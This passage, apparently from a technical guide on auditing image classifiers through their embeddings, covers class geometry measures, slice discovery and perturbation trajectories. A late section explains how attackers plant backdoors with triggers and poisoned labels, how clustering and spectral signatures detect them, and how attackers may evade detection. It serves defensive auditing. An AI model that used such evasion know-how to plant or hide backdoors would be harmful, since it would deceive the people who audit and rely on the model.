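If the covariance matrix of a class has eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 34, so the ratio of the squared sum to the sum of squares is 100/34 = 2.94. A second class with eigenvalues 9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has the same total variance of 10, but its ratio is only 100/81.375 = 1.23 because 90% of its variance lies along one direction. If all D eigenvalues were equal, the ratio would be D.

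A cruder measure, the numerical rank, counts the eigenvalues that are at least one-thousandth of the largest. It is 4 for both classes because a variance of 0.25 counts the same as a variance of 9.

The estimated participation ratio depends on the number of examples. A class of pure noise in 1,000 dimensions has a true ratio of 1,000, but 50 examples give an estimate of about 47. An auditor who compares a common disease with a rare one should therefore draw the same number of examples of each. The ratio is also computed from one class alone, so a high value may reflect variation unrelated to telling the classes apart.

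### Which classes a hidden layer confuses

An average over all classes can hide the result for the one pair that matters. A confusion matrix gives, for every pair of classes s and t, the share of examples of class s that the model assigns to class t. It normally describes only the final predictions, because hidden layers don't make predictions.

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) build a confusion matrix for each hidden layer by training a linear probe on that layer's embeddings and recording its errors on held-out images. They train the probe either on the true labels, to measure how well a linear classifier could separate the classes at that layer, or on the model's own predictions, right or wrong, to track what the model has learned so far. They then draw the matrix as a network, with classes as nodes and confusions as arrows, and use an algorithm to group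 classes that are often confused.

They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At an early layer, the probe often misclassified flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. At the final layer, maples and oaks were often confused. The maples in the data tend to have red or yellow leaves, while the oaks are mostly green. The researchers recoloured five images of each. The model's probability for the oak class fell for all five recoloured oaks, and one maple that it had misclassified became correct. Ten images is a small sample, but recolouring them directly tests whether leaf colour affects the model's predictions.

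Some confusions came from the labels. The network mixed up babies, boys, girls, men and women, so the researchers asked 31 people to label the same images. The people made fewer errors than the network but tended to confuse the same classes.

An ordinary confusion matrix, computed from predictions alone, would also have shown the problems with trees and people, because they were visible at the final layer. The flatfish result is a better argument for looking inside the model, although other researchers had already noticed the anglers. Confusion between classes at an early layer is not necessarily a fault, since later layers may resolve it.

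Probes on hidden layers can also show changes during training that the model's accuracy doesn't reveal. In ResNet-50, classes became easier to separate as training went on. In a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, separability in the early layers rose and then fell. Fröhlich and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of the transformer with 4, 8 and 12 blocks and on a second dataset. They suggest that transformers have to learn to focus on small regions of an image, while convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 do so by design.

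### Separability after random projection

A linear probe uses the best direction it can find in the whole embedding, so it may separate two classes perfectly whether the gap between them is wide or very narrow. Random projection makes the test harder by keeping only a few random directions. Classes that are compact and far apart usually remain separable, while barely separable classes soon mix as fewer directions are kept.

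The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of random directions at which a linear classifier separates the classes with probability of at least one half. A lower value means better separation. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by N_crit, where a "manifold" is the cloud of embeddings from one class.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used capacity to study how much a network's features change in training. They trained versions of VGG-11, an image classifier, varying how fast the inner layers learned relative to the readout. Test accuracy improved even when the inner layers barely changed, whereas the growth in capacity tracked how much the network had learned new features.

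Capacity belongs to a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which also explains why classes are easy or hard to separate. For each random direction, GLUE finds one anchor point in each class. Anchor points resemble the support vectors of a support vector machine, the borderline examples that fix the position of its decision boundary. They can be mixtures of several examples, and they give more weight to the parts of a class that make separation difficult. Three measures describe how they are arranged:

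- **Effective dimension**, D, is the number of directions in which a class's anchor points vary.
- **Effective radius**, R, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin, adjusted for how the centres of different classes align.
- **Effective utility**, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the critical dimension that comes from variation within classes.

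For P classes, they combine into

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

For two classes with D = 10, radius R = 1 and Ψ = 0.95, N_crit is 20/(0.95 × 2), or about 10.5. Halving the radius to 0.5 reduces N_crit to 20/(0.95 × 5), or about 4.2.

Low utility indicates that the classes are compressed too much. Two classes need at least one direction to separate them, even if each has shrunk to a single point. Beyond some stage, making the classes tighter removes variation without making them easier to separate, and utility falls towards zero.

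*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports tests of a related set of GLUE measures on synthetic classes in 1,000 dimensions, where the true geometry was known. Each estimate tracked the property it was meant to measure. Real classes are less regular, so the tests support the calculation but not any particular use of it in an audit.

### Predicting transfer to new classes

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that these measures add information beyond accuracy. It tests whether the geometry of familiar classes predicts how useful an encoder will be for unseen classes.

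The researchers trained networks from five architecture families, including ResNet and VGG, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each architecture and each of two training algorithms, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on its embeddings of CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They used the probe's test accuracy to measure transfer. In some experiments they also used ImageNet classes.

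Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely in transfer. Transfer correlated only weakly and inconsistently with CIFAR-10 accuracy and with simple statistics such as the share of active units. Participation ratio, effective dimension and utility strongly predicted transfer across architectures, network sizes and training algorithms. Higher values went with better transfer, whether measured on test or training images. NC1 and measures based on the model's confidence were weaker or less consistent predictors. Numerical rank predicted transfer in most settings but failed in some, such as VGG-19 with one of the training algorithms.

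Chou and colleagues think that low dimension and utility indicate overspecialised features. A network might recognise cows partly by the grass around them, which works on the training classes but is of little use elsewhere. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the researchers didn't identify the features each network used. The finding also holds only among trained models of similar accuracy. Untrained networks, for example, have very high dimension but transfer poorly.

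The second part of the study used public ImageNet models of 20 architectures for which the PyTorch software library offers two sets of weights, the second with higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers' rule was to choose the set with higher effective dimension and higher utility, and to choose neither unless both differences exceeded the measurement error. They then trained probes on nine other datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

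In the published results, the rule selected one of two sets of weights for 14 architectures, and its choice was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). For one RegNet model, the second set of weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered effective dimension from 11.35 to 9.19 and utility from 0.935 to 0.908. The rule therefore selected the first set, which was better on eight of the nine datasets. On aircraft, the first set's probe reached 40% and the second set's reached 23%.

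Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, which cover all 20 architectures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73%. On the 126 comparisons used for the 73%, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right 40 times, or 32%. The table breaks this down and adds a third rule, always choosing the first set of weights.

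| Architectures with a verdict | Comparisons | Geometric rule correct | Higher ImageNet accuracy correct | Always the first set correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet (8 models) | 72 | 58 | 14 | 58 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Vision transformers (3 models) | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 126 | 92 | 40 | 85 |

The table makes the result look less impressive, because the geometric rule chose the first set for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing that set would have been right 85 times, or 67%. The rule did better only because it correctly favoured the second set for WideResNet-50. More than half of the comparisons also involve one family, RegNet, whose members probably share much of their training procedure. The experiment shows that higher ImageNet accuracy can be a poor reason to choose an encoder, but it is weak evidence that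 geometry can be used to identify when higher accuracy is a good reason. The CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence for that because their training varied much more.

The rule did badly on vision transformers. For the largest, ViT-H/14, it favoured the first set of weights and was right on one of nine datasets. The second set had lower dimension and utility, yet it raised accuracy on a dataset of plant and animal species from 60% to 70%. For ViT-L/16, the rule was right on four of nine datasets, even though this model had the largest difference in dimension of all 14, so a large difference does not guarantee a correct choice. In these pairs, unlike the others, the pretrained encoder was kept frozen for the first set of weights and fine-tuned on ImageNet only for the second.

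The GLUE measures may not be necessary either. Chou and colleagues repeated the test with NC1, numerical rank, the participation ratio, the average distance within classes, and pairs of measures. These were right between 62% and 76% of the time, and some did slightly better than dimension and utility together, though the researchers weren't trying to find a single best measure. An auditor could reasonably start with the participation ratio, which needs only a covariance matrix, although the GLUE analysis used just 50 examples per class, redrawn 100 times.

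The measures are most useful when nothing is known about the new task, because an auditor who has labelled examples of the new classes can train a probe and measure transfer directly. The advantage may disappear if developers retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on flowers and cars, both sets of weights performed about equally well, although the first set sometimes learned faster at the start.

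### When the classes stay the same

In the same study, ordinary test accuracy was the strongest predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, ahead of geometry, although it didn't always work. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same ten classes after changes such as added noise, fog, altered brightness or contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The networks could use their original readouts, so no new probe was needed. The link between compressed classes and poor performance did not hold for these images, and the geometric patterns differed between types of corruption.

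This result matters at least as much to auditors as the transfer result. A hospital that installs a new scanner still wants its model to detect the same diseases, so its situation is closer to the corruption test. If the hospital must choose between models without images from the new scanner, the study gives it more reason to look at ordinary accuracy than at effective dimension.

This seems to conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies, whose accuracy on clean images barely predicted their accuracy on pixelated ones. The most likely explanation is that the copies' clean accuracies were too similar to predict much, whereas accuracies in the CIFAR-10 experiments ranged over seven points. Accuracy can therefore be the best guide when models clearly differ in accuracy and still be useless for choosing between models that are almost equally accurate. Chou and colleagues' result doesn't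 show that geometry would do better when accuracies are that close.

### Why tight classes help with one task and hurt another

Researchers disagree about neural collapse partly because they test different tasks. Harun and colleagues compared two tasks, recognising that an image belongs to none of the known classes and learning new classes with a probe. In a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) and worse at transfer to new classes (−0.60).

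They then built networks meant both to handle new classes and to detect unfamiliar images. They trained the encoder to keep embeddings spread out within each class and added a projector, a pair of fixed layers before the readout, to make the classes collapse. In VGG17, NC1 was 2.18 at the encoder and 0.39 at the projector. Across eight datasets of new classes, probes had an average error rate of 42% on the encoder's embeddings and 66% on the projector's. At a detection threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 65% of unfamiliar images also passed with the projector, compared with 88% with the encoder.

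When familiar classes are tight, more of the space between them is empty, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to land there. But a probe can only learn new breeds of dog from the differences between individual dogs, and the encoder erases those differences if it maps every dog to nearly the same point. Even in the collapsed layer, almost two-thirds of unfamiliar images went undetected, so tight classes alone don't make a model safe against them.

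NC1 does not explain all of the improvement either. In a small vision transformer, Harun and colleagues' method reduced the share of undetected images from 90% to 83% and hardly changed transfer, although NC1 was slightly higher than in the standard network (2.75 against 2.47). Much of their evidence also compares different layers of one network, which differ in more than their degree of collapse. NC1 was a less consistent predictor when Chou and colleagues compared separately trained networks.

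Other results favour tight classes. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for some well-separated data, training can produce both collapse and a vanishing test error. Test error is measured on new examples of the same classes, so this doesn't conflict with poor transfer to different ones. Chou and colleagues cite evidence both for and against tight classes. Galanti and colleagues showed that collapse can extend to new classes if the network has trained on enough classes with many examples each, while Zhu and colleagues improved performance on new data by encouraging more varied features. The number of training classes may explain some of this difference, since a network trained to distinguish hundreds of kinds of object has probably kept more of the features that a new class requires.

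Kotyan and colleagues found that image models with higher accuracy, both on ordinary images and on images altered to fool them, broke their classes into fewer scattered pieces. Models that did better across many datasets showed the same tendency. This is compatible with the finding that compressed classes transfer badly, because a class can be in one piece without being compressed. The measure Kotyan and colleagues used depends only on the ranking of neighbours, so a class that varies in dozens of directions can still count as one piece if no other class's images are mixed in with it.

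The direction of the variation matters too. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that when an encoder trained without labels has to learn new classes from a few examples, those classes need to be tight only along the directions that separate them. As a practical alternative to NC1, *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) recommends dividing the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their centroids. In the brightness example, this ratio is 100.09/4, or about 25, over the whole embedding, which suggests that the classes are badly mixed. Along the class coordinate alone, it is 0.09/4, or about 0.02. The embedding also keeps its variation in brightness, which some later task may need.

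## Finding hidden groups inside a class

The measures so far describe each class as a single group of embeddings. But a label such as "benign" often covers several kinds of case, and a model may be much worse at one kind than at the others. If nobody has labelled these kinds, an auditor can't compute accuracy for each one, but clustering the embeddings within the class can sometimes identify them.

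Suppose a class has 900 common test cases, of which the model gets 98% right, and 100 rare ones, of which it gets 50% right. The model is right in 882 + 50 = 932 cases, so its accuracy for the class is 93.2%, and the auditor has little reason to suspect a problem. If the rare cases form their own cluster, the model's accuracy on it is 50% and the problem is obvious. Real clusters usually mix rare and common cases. In a cluster of 90 rare cases and 210 common ones, the accuracy would be about 84%, which is low enough to attract attention but far above the 50% for rare cases alone.

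### Why one label can cover several groups

Labels are usually coarser than the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised groups within the data, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) mentions a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung if the patient had no chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the model did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis.

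Some groups are hard to classify because they resemble another class. Others are rare in the training data, so training that minimises the average error gives them little weight. Sohoni and colleagues argue that in either case, the group's embeddings should be distributed differently from those of the rest of the class. The prediction depends only on the embedding, so the model would be equally accurate on two groups in a class if their embeddings had the same distribution.

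This argument does not guarantee that embeddings add anything to the model's outputs, or that the rare cases form a separate cluster. In the example, an auditor could use the outputs alone to guess that every case the model gets wrong is rare and every other case is common. The guess would be right for 50% of the rare cases and 98% of the common ones. Embeddings add something only if the rare cases that the model got right lie near the rare cases that it got wrong. Even then, the rare cases could be one end of a continuous cloud.

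### The steps of slice discovery

Researchers call a group of examples with a shared characteristic a slice, and the search for slices with many errors slice discovery. It usually goes as follows:

1. The auditor computes an embedding for every example in a labelled test set, using the model's own encoder or an outside one.
2. The auditor clusters the embeddings within each class. Clustering all the classes together would mostly recover the classes.
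3. The auditor ranks the clusters by error rate and sets aside those with too few examples.
4. Somebody looks at typical members of the worst clusters and describes in words what they have in common.
5. The auditor collects new examples that fit the description, including ones the model gets right, and measures the model's accuracy on them.

Some tools cluster only the errors, which makes it harder to compute an error rate. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for models that locate objects in images, clusters false and missed detections. It then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster before computing the cluster's precision and recall.

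### Clustering the model's own embeddings

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, clusters the vectors that the model passes to its readout. It first reduces them with UMAP, so its clusters need checking in the full space. It uses silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which often contained the rare cases with the most errors, so GEORGE then splits the data further and discards clusters that seem spurious.

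On a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, a classifier separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.957. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these images from the others, and in 70% of runs it also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The AUROC was 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy. The model was weakest on the cases that doctors also found difficult, and the easy images with patches had inflated its overall score.

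GEORGE is less reliable for measuring accuracy on the worst group. Sohoni and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Its accuracy was 95.7% overall but 40.3% for blond men, who were rare in the training data. Its accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster was 56.7%. In Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, accuracy was 97.3% overall, 63.3% for the worst group and 76.8% for the worst cluster. In both cases the clusters showed a serious problem but made it look smaller than it was, probably because they mixed different groups. One CelebA cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of its members.

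Embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image encoder, gave a much purer CelebA cluster, in which 93% of the images showed blond men. Sohoni and colleagues retrained the model to do well on its worst cluster. Accuracy for blond men rose to 53.7% with clusters from the model's own embeddings and to 87.3% with clusters from BiT, close to the 89.3% they achieved with the true group labels. On the other three datasets, the model's own embeddings worked better.

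### Clustering with an outside encoder

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) embeds examples with an outside encoder such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster has its own distribution of embeddings, true classes and predicted classes, so examples with the same kind of error tend to fall in the same cluster. A setting called γ determines how much the classes count relative to the embeddings.

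To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. In tests on natural images, Domino ranked the hidden group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known group on which the model did badly. The groups were rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. Domino found the known groups in only 36% of the settings, though earlier methods found them in at most 23%.

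The comparison of encoders is more informative for an auditor. On natural images, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belonged to the hidden group was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP or BiT embeddings than with the trained classifier's own. The gap was much smaller if the classifier relied on a correlated feature, such as sky when looking for birds. This is probably because a model that uses sky must represent it, but may discard the details that distinguish a rare type of bird.

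For those correlated features, sorting the examples by true and predicted class, as in a confusion matrix, did better than Domino's mixture model, and it needs no embeddings. If the model predicts "bird" wherever there is sky, its false positives are already mostly pictures of sky without birds, so clustering adds little. On rare and mislabelled groups, the mixture model was about twice as good as GEORGE, the next best method.

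Domino's success is weak evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals, because Domino needs only the audited model's predictions. It more strongly supports the idea that embeddings of some kind help to sort the model's errors.

### Newer methods and benchmarks

Many newer methods use groups named from the start instead of unnamed clusters. *HiBug2* (2025) looks for combinations of visual attributes, such as colour or setting, that have many errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose when a vision model might fail, finds examples that fit each proposal and tests statistically whether errors are more common among them. It also provides a benchmark of expert-defined groups for models that locate or outline objects.

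*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark wing", and then predict the class from those. It picks out the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified examples by their scores for these concepts. The researchers compared it with older methods on four datasets with known hidden groups. The table shows what share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belong to the hidden group, averaged over groups. The k-means column shows results for ordinary clustering, which ignores errors.

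| Dataset | k-means | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA (predicting sex) | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Ordinary clustering was almost useless, and GEORGE varied from excellent to poor. Domino was more consistent, but the ten most typical images in a cluster overstated the hidden group's share of the whole cluster. On Waterbirds, the hidden group made up 72% of those images but only 17% of the cluster. An auditor who looked at the ten images would recognise the right group, but then compute its accuracy mostly from images outside it. With CB-SLICE, the hidden group made up 70% of the whole cluster.

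CB-SLICE had a large advantage because its concept labels included the attributes that define the hidden groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. An auditor with those labels could find many of the same failures by computing subgroup accuracy for each attribute. The result on MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, is more interesting because CB-SLICE found an error that nobody had planted. It isolated cases in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2.

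Medical images rarely come with such detailed labels. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a simplified Domino to 22,281 chest X-rays and 68,496 images of skin lesions. They fitted the clusters on separate validation images without using the true classes, so the method can also sort unlabelled images once a model is in use. In a test, they added two artificial marks to X-rays and treated one as unknown. The clusters recovered the accuracy differences that the unknown mark caused.

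On the original X-rays, the method found groups with less than 60% accuracy, although most groups were near 90%. Splitting the images by any of 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. For skin lesions, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of 5%.

The 5% accuracy is less surprising than it looks. The group had so few malignant lesions that this figure means the model wrongly called nearly 700 benign lesions malignant. The clustering used the model's predictions, with γ set to 50, and almost every lesion in the data was benign. Any group made up mainly of lesions that the model called malignant would therefore have very low accuracy, whether or not the lesions had anything else in common. Using separate test images doesn't remove this effect, because the method also uses the predictions for those images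 to assign them to groups. Sorting the test images by predicted class would be a useful comparison.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that clinicians may be unable to interpret a cluster of medical images, even if the model makes many errors on it. Their system, CAPRA, estimates named attributes such as age group and image quality from the image itself, after calibration on a small set of labelled patients. They report that its groups match known causes of failure more closely than clusters of embeddings do. Some of this advantage is expected because CAPRA starts from these attributes, and it can't name a cause that isn't among them.

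### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is useful only if somebody can work out what it contains. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. They used a model that detects everyday objects and ran slice discovery on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, wrote down where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which was which.

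The researchers then searched for other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
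| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the beliefs people formed from its slices were wrong, and a developer who acted on the wrong ones might have collected the wrong training data.

Participants had no reliable way to tell which of their beliefs were wrong. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of PlaneSpot and Domino slices. The three people who saw each slice all gave the same description for only 25% of slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

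Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause the problem by selecting for errors. Suppose a model detects 90% of 200 giraffes behind fences, and an algorithm returns a slice containing 15 of the 20 giraffes the model missed and five it detected. The model's accuracy on the slice is 25%, and "giraffes behind fences" describes every picture in it, even though the model detects most giraffes behind fences. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, which the auditor then tests on all the examples that fit a description.

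The study appears to have no published replication. Its percentages are rough because it used only 15 students and a single model. Nobody knows whether a radiologist would do better with X-rays than the students did with broccoli. But the selection problem doesn't depend on the viewer's expertise, so experts need to test their descriptions too.

### Too many clusters, and clusters of style

The result depends on the number of clusters the auditor chooses. Rare cases get absorbed into a large cluster if there are too few, and some clusters have low accuracy by chance if there are too many. If the auditor in the opening example divided the 1,000 cases at random into 20 groups of 50, the worst group would typically contain about seven errors and have an accuracy of 86%, against 93.2% overall. Sohoni and colleagues found that too many clusters made their estimates of the worst group's accuracy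 unstable and too pessimistic.

There is no standard way to choose the number of clusters. GEORGE uses the silhouette score, while Bissoto and colleagues always used 15 clusters. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which groups test examples by the training examples that influenced their predictions, lets the user set a rule and returns the largest groups that satisfy it. The shuffling check for projections can be adapted to clusters from any of these methods. The auditor shuffles which cases in the class count as errors, repeats the whole search and compares the real worst cluster with the worst clusters from the shuffled data.

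In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran a toolkit for auditing embeddings on synthetic data in which the groups didn't differ. Three of the toolkit's detectors raised a false alarm every time. None of the three was a clustering method, but an auditor can test clustering for false alarms in the same way.

A cluster can also be real but irrelevant. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered handwritten digits, 60% of runs split the sevens into two groups with different handwriting. Bissoto and colleagues' skin-lesion clusters followed the colour and size of the lesion and hardly reflected the patient's sex. Splitting the images by colour or size alone did not reveal the large differences in accuracy found between the clusters, so a cluster's visible common feature isn't necessarily the cause of its errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure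 of slice coherence that needs no group labels. Given Johnson and colleagues' results, a high score on such a measure can't replace a test on new examples.

Finally, some clusters appear in some runs but not in others. The cluster of lesions that had needed a biopsy was missing from 30% of GEORGE's runs, so an auditor who trained and clustered only once could have overlooked it. It's worth repeating the clustering with different seeds and samples and recording how often the same cases end up together.

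### Detecting planted behaviour

Clustering can also reveal a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small sticker, and labels them as a target class. The trained model then assigns that class to inputs with the trigger. It behaves normally on clean inputs, as Ren, Luo and Li (2026) note in *APEX*, so its accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal the backdoor, and subgroup accuracy and calibration on the same data are unlikely to either.

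However, the poisoned examples may stand out in the training data. Clean members of the target class have the features of that class, while poisoned ones have the trigger and often the features of the class they came from. Two techniques from 2018 use this difference. Activation clustering divides each class's embeddings into two clusters, and the auditor checks whether one is suspiciously small or distinct. Spectral signatures scores each example by its squared distance from the class centroid along the first principal component of the class's embeddings.

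To see when a spectral signature works, suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned and the mean of the poisoned examples lies a distance d from the mean of the clean ones. This separation adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two means. Let d be 10, and let the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, perhaps lighting, where it is 3.

If 5% of the class is poisoned, the gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance, for a total of 5.75. This exceeds the variance of 3 for lighting, so the method finds the right direction. Poisoned examples then have an average score of about 91, and clean ones about 1. If only 0.5% is poisoned, the total variance is about 1.5, and the method picks the lighting direction instead. The poisoned examples are as far from the clean ones as before, but their scores no longer stand out.

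Both techniques require the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. They can also raise false alarms, because a genuine rare group produces the same pattern as a poisoned one, and an algorithm set to split a class into two clusters will do so even if the class has no hidden group. Someone has to check the suspicious examples before removing them, or the cleaning could delete the patients the model most needs to learn from. An attacker who knows about these tests can also try to make the poisoned embeddings resemble the clean ones, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

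Ren and colleagues' method needs access to the model's internals but not its training data. It adds random noise to the activations at every layer and records the predicted class over many repeats. With enough noise, the input hardly affects the prediction, so the remaining pattern reflects the model itself. In their experiments, backdoored models under this noise concentrated their predictions on the target class, while clean models spread theirs more widely. They describe the pattern more generally as a sign of biases learned in training, so a strong preference for one class is a reason to search for a trigger but doesn't prove that one exists.

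## Tracing an embedding while the input is perturbed

The analyses so far use unmodified inputs. An auditor can also gradually change an input, for example by increasingly blurring an image, and record its embedding at each step. This sequence of embeddings is called a perturbation trajectory. It can show an input approaching the decision boundary before the prediction changes, but the distance the embedding moves does not reliably indicate how close the prediction is to changing.

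### Recording a trajectory

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose changes that leave the correct answer the same.
2. Set several severities, from barely noticeable to strong.
3. Pair every perturbed input with its original.
4. Record the embedding, margin and predicted class at each severity.
5. Measure control drift, the distance between embeddings of unrelated inputs.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested models that answer questions about images. They shifted each image by up to 16 pixels, cropped or padded its edges, shrank it, rotated it by 30 degrees and printed text on it. People would still recognise the content, but a rotation can change the right answer to a question about where objects are. The researchers therefore also tried blur, compression and noise on a small set of images. Some predictions still changed, even though these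 perturbations can't move objects.

A strong perturbation can also remove the information needed to classify an input. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial clouds to satellite images at five severities, from about 20% of the pixels to full coverage. If nobody could classify the scene through the clouds, an error doesn't show a flaw in the model. Asking people to label some of the most strongly perturbed inputs is a simple way to find the highest severity worth testing.

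Some perturbations change several things at once. Text printed on an image adds words, but it also adds edges and covers part of the picture. Wani and colleagues separated these effects using three boxes of the same size: one with an instruction such as "Answer is A", one with random characters and one empty.

The auditor should apply each change before the model's usual preprocessing, as Lehmann and colleagues did, because a deployed model also normalises unusual images with statistics from its training data. It also helps to keep computing the margin for the class the model originally predicted. This margin shrinks as the model gets closer to predicting another class, and turns negative when the prediction changes.

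Wani and colleagues measured the average distance between unrelated images, using 1,000 random pairs, and reported drift as a percentage of this control drift. They also used Cohen's d, the difference between average drift and average control drift divided by their typical spread. Both measures depend on which pairs serve as the control. If unrelated images are 10 units apart on average and images of the same class are 5 units apart, a drift of 3 is 30% of the first distance and 60% of the second.

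### Measures of movement

In the formulas below, h₀ is the embedding of the original input, h₁ to h_T are the embeddings at increasing severities, and μ_k is the centroid of class k.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at severity t | ‖h_t − h₀‖ | Distance from the original |
| Net displacement | ‖h_T − h₀‖ | Drift at the highest severity |
| Path length | Σ ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖ | Total distance travelled |
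| Movement towards class k | ‖h₀ − μ_k‖ − ‖h_t − μ_k‖ | Positive if the input has moved closer to the centroid |
| Flip rate | Changed predictions / all perturbed inputs | Share of perturbed inputs with a new predicted class |

Path length equals net displacement if the embedding moves in a straight line, and exceeds it otherwise. Adding severities can lengthen the measured path but never shorten it, so path lengths are comparable only between trajectories measured at the same severities.

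Random noise can also make the path longer. Suppose the auditor draws new noise at each severity, and each draw moves the embedding 1 unit from the original in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so consecutive embeddings are about √2 ≈ 1.4 units apart. Each new severity adds that distance to the path, while the drift stays at 1. To avoid this, the auditor can keep the noise pattern fixed and change only its strength.

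The flip rate depends on whether the auditor counts perturbed versions or images. If each image has eight perturbed versions and exactly one of them flips, the flip rate across versions is 12.5%, yet every image is vulnerable. Wani and colleagues therefore also report the share of images with at least one flip. That share tends to rise with the number of versions, so comparing models on it requires the same number of versions for each model.

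Tracking an embedding's movement towards or away from a class can reveal a weakness that causes no errors. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes photographs of toy animals in gradually changing orientations. CLIP identified the animals correctly throughout, but their similarity to the right description dropped when they were upside down. An auditor could have seen this drop from the outputs alone, because CLIP uses these similarities as its class scores.

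### Trajectories through the layers

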